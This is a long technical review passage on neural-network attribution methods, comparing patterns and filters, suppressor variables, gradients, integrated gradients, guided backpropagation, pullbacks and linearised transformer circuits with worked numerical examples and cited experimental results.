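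One experiment used a model trained to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. Setting applicants' top-ranked features to the average reduced the predicted risk much faster when the interventional version chose the features, because the observational version gives credit to features that the model may not use. Another experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational version found more of the 40. The sparse model trained on this data tended to pick only some genes from each correlated group, and a biologist wants to know about the others too.

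Patterns can also include inputs to which a neuron gives zero weight. If x₁ and x₂ are both equal to y and the weights are (1, 0), the pattern is (1, 1). A neuron that detects cows could have grass in its pattern without using the grass, because cows and grass appear together in its part of the image. PatternAttribution avoids this for a single neuron because it multiplies the pattern by the weights.

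Those who want explanations to be true to the data worry about suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical association with the target but improve predictions by helping to remove noise from other inputs. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. In images, lighting can be a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) describes how a classifier might use the pixels under a watermark to subtract the watermark.

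In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what many methods do with a suppressor. In their model, only x₁ is related to the class, but its noise is correlated with the noise in x₂, the suppressor. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

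The gradient, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to predictions near the input) and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image) all give x₂ a non-zero score, while patterns give x₂ exactly zero. Measures based on deleting or shuffling features also credit x₂, because the classifier gets worse without it. Keeping the correlations in a Shapley value doesn't solve the problem either, since Wilming and colleagues found that the observational version still credits the suppressor. "True to the data" can therefore mean several things, and Sarpong and Commey sensibly recommend that any paper using Shapley values name the version it computes.

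*Explainable AI needs formalization* formalizes the requirement as the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. Most popular methods lack it, though Haufe and colleagues argue that people rely on it whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, look for new scientific relationships or choose interventions.

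They also argue that describing the model's function is not enough for these purposes. The weights (1, −1) remove noise when the inputs share a distractor, but would combine two separate pieces of evidence if the inputs were independent. If a hiring model has a large weight on applicants' sex, it might be using sex as evidence about performance or removing the influence of sex from some other feature. An employer would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the weights alone.

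Part of the disagreement arises because "changing an input" can mean two things. When the heart beats harder, both sensor readings rise and the classifier's output stays the same. When someone edits only the second reading, the output changes. The gradient correctly measures the effect of that edit. The pattern correctly shows that the heartbeat doesn't affect the output, as long as the sensors keep working as they did in the training data.

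One side judges an explanation by whether it predicts how the output would change if someone altered the input, including in ways that never happen naturally. The other judges it by whether it identifies the parts of the input that carry information about the target, or about the neuron's output when there is no outside target. Neither standard makes the other wrong. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, which would include suppressors.

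They propose starting from what a particular user needs to know, stating that as a formal problem, and only then designing a method and testing it on data with known answers. The statistical association property is a modest start. It rules out some errors but does not define a good explanation, since a method that marked nothing as important would satisfy it. How much suppressors matter in practice is also unclear. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors occur widely in real data, but the evidence from Wilming and colleagues comes from artificial data, including an earlier benchmark in which most methods highlighted suppressors. Wilming and colleagues also do not expect real suppressors always to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

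### Patterns for non-linear models

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) used Wilming and colleagues' two-feature model to test whether removing correlations from the data before training avoids the problem. Whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, generally left the suppressor with a non-zero weight. Only partial regression, which removes from each feature what the others can predict, set the suppressor's weight to zero.

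Patterns have a more basic limitation, because they relate each feature to the output separately. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 at random and y is their product. Neither feature is correlated with y, so both get a pattern score of zero, although together they determine y. Any method that analyzes one feature at a time will miss such interactions.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen address this with PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). The method first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. It then converts that model's weights into a pattern, using training examples weighted by their similarity to the input. Near (1, 1), the product of x₁ and x₂ rises with either feature, so both can now get credit.

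Gjølbye and colleagues add a suppressor, x₃, in their own example. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose derivative with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂. The gradient therefore almost always gives x₃ a nonzero score, even though x₃ contains only the distractor d. They calculate that PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of exactly zero, and in a simulation the score was close to zero.

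However, this calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, while PatternLocal weights examples by their distance from the input, which changes the covariances. In the two-input example, with normally distributed y and ε of variance 1 and a Gaussian weighting kernel of variance 10, the pattern is about (0.92, −0.08), close to the correct (1, 0). With a kernel variance of 0.1, it is about (0.52, −0.48), almost the same as the uncorrected weights. In a small enough neighbourhood, the data vary about equally in all directions, so the distractor can no longer be identified from their covariances. Making PatternLocal more local therefore makes it worse at removing suppressors.

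Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which small block shapes determine the class and smoothed background noise creates suppressors. Earlier tests on this benchmark had exposed weaknesses in PatternNet and PatternAttribution. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, when the class depended on an interaction between two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But simple edge detectors, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better for moving shapes on smoothed noise, where the shapes' sharp outlines make them easy to find. On brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges, the edge detectors failed in the published examples, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

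These results probably show PatternLocal at its best. The group tuned every method's settings against the correct answers, which are not known for real images. PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up with one another, as medical scans do. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that natural photographs, the kind of image DeconvNet and guided backpropagation were developed for, may not meet this requirement.

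*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) handles interactions by adding causal knowledge. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. With ordinary Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates appears to make diabetes less likely, because a large breakfast could also explain a high glucose reading. The paper's method instead measures how much knowing the carbohydrate intake would help predict diabetes if someone had set the glucose level from outside. It wouldn't help, so carbohydrates get a score of zero.

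This removes the misleading association while still accounting for interactions, but it requires a diagram of what causes what. A doctor might be able to draw one for blood tests, but no one has one for the pixels of a photograph. The method also explains how the features relate to diabetes, not how a particular network uses them, so it is at the "true to the data" extreme.

The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to hidden layers, where researchers look for directions that represent concepts such as stripes. They usually train a linear classifier to detect the concept and take its weights as the direction. In a toy experiment, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that distractors turn these weights away from the true direction, while a pattern recovers it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) finds both filters and patterns in sparse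 autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features. The encoder acts as a set of filters that compute how active each feature is, and the decoder acts as a set of patterns that rebuild the hidden state.

The choice between filter and pattern matters when someone wants to delete a concept from a hidden state. According to the same paper, removing the filter direction disables only one detector, whereas removing the pattern removes the linear information itself. In the two-input example, removing the filter direction (1, −1) from the input leaves a multiple of x₁ + x₂ = y + 2ε, which still partly predicts y. Removing the pattern (1, 0) leaves only x₂ = ε, which contains no information about y.

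## The case for the exact gradient and its linear relatives

The gradient describes the function a network computes, and its definition doesn't depend on backpropagation, which is just a fast way to calculate it. Anyone who doubts a pixel's score can change the pixel slightly and check whether the output moves as predicted. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can't be checked this way, because they are defined only by the steps of the calculation and not by a quantity the result should equal. On this view, a reversed pass has a clear meaning only if it computes something that can be defined without mentioning the pass.

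Simonyan and colleagues found that DeconvNet differs from the gradient only at the ReLUs. They concluded that the gradient generalises DeconvNet, since one can compute the gradient for a neuron in any layer, including the class score layer.

They took a large derivative to mean that a small change to the pixel would affect the score, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. To locate objects for a 2013 ImageNet contest, they used the 5% of pixels with the largest derivatives as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the smallest as samples of the background. A colour-segmentation program then outlined the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on class labels. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is. However, the segmentation program also contributed to the result, and a box around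 an object does not show which of its pixels the network used.

### Scores that add up to the output

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel doubles every weighted sum, so the same neurons stay active and the output doubles too. The scores therefore add up exactly to the output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) credits this observation to work on image denoising by Mohan and colleagues (2019).

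The small network computed by hand has no biases, so it can serve as a check. Its input was (2, 1), and its outputs were 1 for A and −5 for B.

| Method | Scores times input, A | Total for A | Scores times input, B | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6, −5 | 1 | −2, −3 | −5 |
| DeconvNet | 4, −2 | 2 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8, −4 | 4 | 2, −1 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation's totals of 4 and 1 equal the first hidden neuron's contributions to the two outputs. They omit the third hidden neuron's contributions of −3 and −6.

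Most image classifiers have biases, and gradient times input leaves out their contribution to the output. For example, ReLU(x − 1) equals 2 at x = 3, but gradient times input gives 3. In their formal analysis, Satkiewicz and colleagues treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, which accounts for the missing −1. The extra input also gets a score, but no pixel in the heatmap shows it.

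Adding up to the output is also a weak test, because a rule that only recovers the input image can pass it. One such rule multiplies the image by the output and divides by the sum of the squared pixel values, without using the network's weights. For A, it gives (0.4, 0.2), and multiplying by the input gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. For B, it gives (−2, −1), which leads to a total of −5. Both totals match the outputs exactly, but the rule gives the same picture for every neuron, apart from sign and brightness.

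### The sensitivity axiom

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. They took this approach because they could not find an experiment that separated a method's faults from the model's, or from artefacts of altering the images.

Their sensitivity axiom compares the input with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. If the two differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

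DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. In the network f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers f from 2 to 1, so x₂ must get a non-zero score at (3, 1). The gradient there is (1, −1), but both methods return (1, 0) because the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) on the way back is −1, and the backward ReLU blocks it. They also give x₂ a score of zero at every other input, although for any x₁ above 1 the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1.

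In their main text, Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this failure to the mask from the forward pass. That explanation cannot be right for DeconvNet, which has no such mask, but the counterexample still holds because the backward ReLU alone is enough to cause the failure.

The plain gradient breaks the axiom too. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. A network's output can flatten in the same way when its confidence is high, so the gradient may assign little or no importance to the evidence that produced that confidence.

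The gradient's zero is still correct for small changes, since nudging x at 2 has no effect. Guided backpropagation's zero for x₂ in the other example is wrong for both small and large changes.

Another of their axioms, implementation invariance, says that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. The gradient satisfies it because a derivative depends only on the function. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, also satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Sundararajan and colleagues criticized DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for violating the axiom, but guided backpropagation violates it too. For example, one network might compute −x directly, and another might compute it as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). At x = 1, guided backpropagation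 gives −1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues repaired the gradient by averaging it along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integrated gradient for feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness, and it holds even when the network has biases.

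The result depends on the baseline. In the example with two inputs, a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5), which adds up to the change from 0 to 1. A baseline of (3, 0) gives (0, −1), which adds up to the change from 2 to 1. Both are correct, but they explain changes from different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

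"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also argues for using a straight line as the path. According to the paper, only averaging gradients along some path satisfies implementation invariance, completeness and two further axioms. One requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores, and the other requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to equal the weighted sum of their scores. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features alike.

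Averaging over several paths instead gives Shapley values. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations for most networks. It helped its inventors find a design fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms got identical scores even though they had different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

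Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. For example, both x/2 and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in each case. At x = 2, however, the first function is still rising and the second is flat. The plain gradient distinguishes them, with values of 0.5 and 0 respectively.

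### Why gradients look noisy

The main practical complaint about gradient pictures of trained networks is that they are often speckled. One cause is the abrupt switching of ReLUs. In a numerical example of a case that Satkiewicz and colleagues describe, the output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂). At (5, 0.1), both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (1, 0). At (5, −0.1), the second ReLU is inactive and the gradient is (1, 1). The output changes only from 5 to 4.9, but the score of x₂ jumps from 0 to 1. Max pooling causes similar jumps when two positions in a window have almost the same value.

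A deep network contains many such switches, and some are always close to flipping. So the speckle accurately reflects how much the function's slope varies from point to point. But each slope may describe the function only over changes too small to matter. Predicting what happens when a patch of the image disappears requires a description that holds over larger changes. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both try to provide one by averaging true gradients.

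### Pullbacks

Satkiewicz and colleagues question whether the gradient is the right object to use and propose the pullback, W(x)ᵀu, instead. Here W(x) is the matrix the network applies at the input x, and u selects the output to explain. Apart from biases, the dot product of the pullback and the input gives the selected output, just as the dot product of a linear neuron's weight vector and its input gives that neuron's output. They therefore regard the pullback as the natural extension of a weight vector. The gradient contains an additional term for how W(x) changes with x.

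This argument does not settle the matter, because a linear model's weight vector is also its gradient. The pullback and the gradient both extend that vector to nonlinear models, but they measure different things. Suppose a normalisation layer divides its inputs by their length. For the input (3, 4), the length is 5 and the first output is 3/5 = 0.6. The pullback treats the 5 as a constant and gives (0.2, 0). Multiplying this by the input and summing gives 0.6, the first output. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and the same calculation gives zero, because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged.

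So the pullback, unlike the gradient, accounts for the output. But it gives x₂ a score of zero, even though raising x₂ lowers the first output. The pullback therefore fails the sensitivity axiom whenever a feature acts only through a part of the network that the pullback treats as constant. Guided backpropagation fails the axiom on the same kind of case.

In networks with only linear layers, ReLU and max pooling, the exact pullback is the gradient, so it looks just as noisy. For these networks, Satkiewicz and colleagues propose SoftPullback, which softens the switches in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. It replaces the ReLU's mask with Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the temperature τ is 0.6. A neuron with z = 0.3 passes 69% of the signal, and one with z = −0.3 passes 31%. Max pooling shares the signal among all positions in the window in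 proportion to exp(z/τ), with τ = 0.3. If a window holds 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a signal of 5 splits into about 0.36, 3.69, 0.70 and 0.26, whereas the exact gradient would send all 5 to the second position.

PullbackAscent takes this step five times, each time moving the image a fixed distance along the soft pullback and then recomputing the pullback at the new image. The explanation is the difference between the final image and the original. If W(x) stayed constant, every step would raise the score, but W(x) changes as the image moves, so the score may not rise.

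### How pullbacks compare with gradients

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with three trained classifiers: ResNet50, VGG and PVT, a transformer designed for images. They compared gradient and pullback versions, otherwise identical, of four methods: a single backward pass, repeated ascent, SmoothGrad, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as the image. Comparing each pair on five quality measures for each classifier gave 60 comparisons.

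Pullbacks were better in 46 of the 60 comparisons, worse in 7 and not clearly different in 7. These counts are based on 95% confidence intervals, without a correction for multiple comparisons. Pullbacks were better in all 12 comparisons on Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in the score when noise replaces patches of the image. They were also better in all 12 on Focus, which measures whether a map for one class is concentrated on that class's images in a mosaic.

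Five of the seven losses were on Monotonicity Correlation, which checks whether groups of pixels with higher scores have larger effects on the output. They occurred for three of the four pairs on PVT and for the two noise-averaging pairs on VGG. In the other two losses, the single pass on PVT also became slightly less stable under small changes to the image, and the FusionGrad version on ResNet50 did worse on Faithfulness Correlation, a similar test of whether higher-scoring patches matter more.

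The table shows Infidelity and Random Logit, a measure that did not count towards the 60. Random Logit is the correlation between the maps for the correct class and for another class chosen at random. Lower is better for both measures.

| Network | Method | Infidelity | Random Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Gradient | 83.3 | 0.032 |
| | SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.062 |
| | GradientAscent | 29.5 | 0.002 |
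| | PullbackAscent | 5.4 | 0.212 |
| VGG | Gradient | 100.1 | 0.053 |
| | SoftPullback | 16.3 | 0.064 |
| | GradientAscent | 18.5 | 0.001 |
| | PullbackAscent | 5.6 | 0.136 |
| PVT | Gradient | 8.9 | 0.030 |
| | SoftPullback | 6.3 | 0.006 |
| | GradientAscent | 4.5 | 0.006 |
| | PullbackAscent | 1.6 | 0.121 |

PullbackAscent cut Infidelity by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet50, 3.3 on VGG and 2.8 on PVT compared with GradientAscent. Integrated gradients, despite their axiomatic basis, scored 66.8 on ResNet50 and did worse than the plain gradient on PVT. They also took 9.4 seconds for ten images on ResNet50, compared with 0.1 seconds for SoftPullback and 0.4 for PullbackAscent.

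The Random Logit scores are less favourable. PullbackAscent's maps for different classes resembled one another much more than GradientAscent's did. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the method reuses visual features that classes share, but a method that partly redrew the image would also produce this result. SoftPullback's average correlations are low, but they vary a lot between images, and positive and negative values cancel in the average. On ResNet50, the standard deviation across images was 0.42 for SoftPullback and 0.23 for the gradient, so a typical pair of SoftPullback maps was more strongly correlated, positively or negatively, than a typical pair of gradient maps.

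PullbackAscent produces strikingly clear pictures. When the selected class is "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostriches. This is an impressive demonstration of what the network associates with ostriches, but it is closer to synthesis than to attribution because the pictures show features that the original images lack. Clarity was also already one of Zeiler and Fergus's reasons for preferring DeconvNet's rule to the gradient's.

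### Whether softening is another unproved rule

The soft pullback does not meet the definition of the exact pullback. In the small network computed by hand, softening the ReLUs in the backward pass with τ = 0.6 changes the scores for A from (3, −5) to about (2.71, −4.71). The products of these scores and the input add up to 0.71 instead of 1. The soft pullback is not the gradient of a smoother network either, because the forward pass still uses hard switches.

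Satkiewicz and colleagues justify softening as an approximation to the average pullback over nearby inputs. If a neuron's sum has a Gaussian distribution with mean z and standard deviation τ, the neuron is active with probability Φ(z/τ). To apply this to a whole network, they must assume that neurons vary independently, which is doubtful when neighbouring neurons share most of their inputs. SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby inputs directly, without that assumption, yet its Infidelity on ResNet50 was 66.9, about eleven times SoftPullback's. The comparison isn't decisive, because SmoothGrad used a limited number of samples and its own noise level, but it suggests that softening may work for some reason other than the one given.

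On ResNet50 and VGG, an unsoftened pullback would have been identical to the gradient, so softening produced every improvement in the single-pass comparison. Satkiewicz and colleagues used the exact pullback on PVT, whose gates are already smooth. It beat the gradient on three of the five measures and lost on two, by small margins. Doubling the temperature of PVT's activation functions made all five worse. The best-defined version of the method therefore has the weakest results, and the large gains come from softening, which no proof supports.

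Softening is still a milder departure from the gradient than guided backpropagation. It keeps negative signals, so the scores for B in the small network remain (−1, −3). Like the gradient, it is linear in the selector, and it approaches the exact gradient as τ approaches zero. These properties remove the known reason why guided backpropagation's pictures look alike for every class. They don't establish what a soft pullback measures, and the support for it is so far experimental.

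### Linear maps in language models

Transformers suit pullbacks because most of their non-linear parts apply a multiplier to a signal. Normalisation divides a vector by a scale. The activation function multiplies each sum by a gate. Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. Holding the scales, gates and attention weights constant at their values for a particular prompt makes the rest of the computation linear.

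Golden did this for models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The resulting matrices, one per token, reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary derivative did not reproduce it. A few directions dominated each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most".

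Freezing the multipliers guarantees that the error will be tiny, so the result mainly confirms that the software is correct. It is not evidence that the matrices explain the prediction. Golden also notes that the match holds only at the exact input and that the matrices would be very different at a nearby input.

There is also more than one way to freeze a transformer. Many models multiply two signals that both depend on the input. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Gradient times input gives each signal 6, for a total of 12. Golden freezes one signal and assigns all 6 to the other. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) halves the gradient, so each signal gets 3. Both conventions add up to the correct total, so that is no reason to prefer either.

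Jafari and colleagues, however, tested their convention against interventions. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Their method, RelP, does the same but takes the gradient through the frozen network, following rules from LRP.

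They used 100 pairs of prompts about who gave an object to whom, with the names swapped between the two prompts. For GPT-2 Large's MLPs, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention, the correlation with the true effects of patching was 0.006 for estimates from plain gradients and 0.956 for RelP's. RelP also did better in the other models they tried, including versions of Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller. One reason may be that RelP ignores how a component changes the attention weights, so a token that matters only by redirecting attention gets no credit.

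The gradient describes the effects of small changes, whereas patching makes large ones. The result is striking because the frozen map, although wrong about small changes, can evidently predict the effects of large ones better than the gradient does.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied nearly the same rules to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. (This is not the Arora of the reversal theorem.) The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the neurons, kept the top ones, set all others to their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. The frozen map found better sets of neurons than integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. They ran the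 final test on the original model, so any neurons chosen wrongly because of errors in the linear version would have lowered the score.

In a second task, a related model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing the activity of a single highly ranked neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

Other researchers use the frozen map to propose candidates, which they then test in other ways. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) freezes normalisation, gates and attention in Pythia to select a broad pool of neurons for causal tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores components with the same kind of replacement model, which changes the backward pass but no forward values.

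*Matryoshka Attribution* learns a ranking of components instead of computing scores with a fixed backward rule. At each step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, it scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It also beat gradient times input, integrated gradients and a version of LRP for transformers in the paper's own tests. The first adjustment is equivalent to a form of gradient times input, and thousands of further adjustments correct the ranking using the actual effects of replacing components.

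## Tests of whether different neurons give different pictures

An exactly defined method can still produce pictures that look the same for different neurons. The gradients of a dog score and a cat score both describe the network correctly, but if they look the same, a viewer can't learn anything specific to dogs from either. To test whether the pictures differ, researchers keep the switches and masks from one photograph and repeat the reversed pass with different selectors, so that only the neuron changes. Zeiler and Fergus had changed both the photograph and the neuron.

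The test assumes that different neurons respond to different things. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, checked this without running the network backwards. For each neuron in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, they collected the N image patches that activated it most. They then found the smallest number of classes, M, that accounted for a fixed share of the activation. Their index, (N − M)/(N − 1), is 1 when a single class is enough and falls towards 0 as M grows. They found neurons highly selective for digital clocks in the second convolutional layer, for cardoons (thistle-like plants) in the third and for ladybirds in the fifth. So if a method gives every neuron the same picture, the method is probably the cause.

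### Eight reversed networks and three selectors

Mahendran and Vedaldi first compared their eight reversed networks on a photograph of a trilobite, a fossil with many fine ridges. They always selected the most active neuron in the last pooling layer. The four networks with a backward ReLU recovered the fossil's edges, while the others gave fuzzy patches. Switches mattered less than expected. When guided backpropagation sent each signal to the centre of its pooling window instead of using switches, its picture was arguably crisper than DeconvNet's with switches. The masks from the forward pass sharpened the edges further.

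They then fixed the record from a photograph of a house in AlexNet and tried three selectors:

- the most active neuron
- another neuron chosen at random, provided that its picture was not blank
- a random mixture, which gave every neuron in the layer a random non-negative weight

Mahendran and Vedaldi did this for DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and the gradient, starting once from the last pooling layer and once from the class scores. The pictures barely differed, and those that started from the class scores differed least. The mixture provides the strongest evidence, because it does not represent any neuron. They concluded that the record dominates the result, and that reversed networks therefore describe individual neurons poorly, especially deep ones.

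They judged the similarity by eye, after rescaling each picture by its own range of values, so they could have missed a small but systematic difference between two pictures. This hardly matters to someone who uses the pictures in the ordinary way, by looking at them.

The pictures clearly differed in how much of the image they covered, but this difference came from the network's connections. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can reach it through those connections. A neuron in AlexNet's last pooling layer has a limited receptive field, so its picture covers only part of the image, while a class neuron's picture can cover all of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi got a similarly limited patch from a network with random filters. They also found that the receptive field was larger than it looked in the pictures. When they raised the pixel values to the power 0.1, which turns 0.001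 into about 0.5, faint signals appeared well outside the visible patch.

The fading towards the edges is expected from stacked filters. Two layers of three-pixel filters with equal weights reach five pixels, with total weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, because more paths lead to the middle pixel. A viewer could easily mistake this fading for evidence that the neuron responds most to whatever is in the middle. Two neurons at opposite corners of a layer will also give pictures in opposite corners, even if the method uses no other information about them. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided this second problem by comparing neurons at the same central position.

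Activation maximisation, which synthesises an image for a neuron, avoids this weakness. It starts from noise instead of a photograph that already activates the neuron, and it recomputes the switches and masks every time the image changes.

### How much of the image the record contains

If the record dominates the picture, it must contain a lot of information about the photograph. To measure how much, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained inverse networks like those Dosovitskiy and Brox had introduced, but gave them parts of the record as well as the layer's activations. Switches alone gave a reconstruction error 36% lower than masks alone. With both, the error was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone.

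So the switches are the more informative part of the record, although the masks did more to sharpen the reversed pictures. These findings are compatible because a trained inverse network can learn to use any information in the record, whereas a reversed pass uses the record only to determine which signals pass through and where they go. The error figures therefore show how much can be recovered from the record, not how much of it reaches a DeconvNet picture.

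Mahendran and Vedaldi explain why the record dominates by analogy with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. If all the amplitudes are replaced with random values but the phases are kept, the edges of the image remain recognisable. Adding Δθ to the phase of a wave with frequency ω moves the wave by −Δθ/ω, and adding π swaps its peaks and troughs. Phase therefore carries both location and sign, or polarity.

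In a reversed network, the switches store where filters responded most strongly, and the backward ReLU preserves polarity by keeping the signal non-negative, like the activations of the forward pass. The selector can therefore change mostly the strength of the signals, which corresponds to amplitude. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pictures made from random non-negative selectors look rather like a photograph with randomised amplitudes.

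The analogy is not a proof, and it fits the gradient badly. The gradient has no backward ReLU, so its signal at a given place can be positive for one selector and negative for another, which corresponds to a change of phase. The gradient should therefore depend more on the selector than the other two methods do. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not see this in their pictures, but it appeared in later studies.

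### Finding an object without knowing which neuron to explain

Simonyan and colleagues had used the gradient of a class score to locate objects, which seems to conflict with the claim that the picture hardly depends on the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi resolved this conflict with a segmentation test on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the main object. They ran the reversed pass from the most active class neuron and took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. They then gave the resulting map to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough guess of the foreground into a precise outline.

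The scores below are percentages for intersection over union, which is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them.

| Starting map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| DeconvNet | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| Fixed blob in the centre, no network | 46.27 | 46.27 |

An earlier method that had also learned from object outlines and bounding boxes scored 57.3, so the gradient did well for a network trained only on class labels. DeconvNet uses the switches but not the masks, and it was barely better than the blob. This suggests that the masks carry much of the information about where the object is.

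A method can do well on this test without any neuron selectivity. Trained filters respond more to objects than to backgrounds, and the masks record where they responded. If a photograph has one main object, a reversed pass that follows the masks will find it whichever class neuron it starts from. The photographs provide some evidence that the class matters little. They came from 445 categories, of which only 215 were among the 1,000 classes that the networks had learned. For photographs from the other categories, the selected neuron stood for a different class. That class may have been closely related, though, and the published scores do not separate these photographs from the rest.

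The test also shows that a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate. Guided backpropagation gave much sharper maps than the gradient but no better outlines. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better from a diffuse map than from one that marks only the object's edges.

### Measurements over many photographs

Two years later, Nie and colleagues measured how much the maps differed instead of judging by eye. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random, made a map for each and calculated the distance between the maps as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. They did this in VGG-16 with trained weights and again with random ones. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. In the trained network, DeconvNet's distance was slightly larger than guided backpropagation's.

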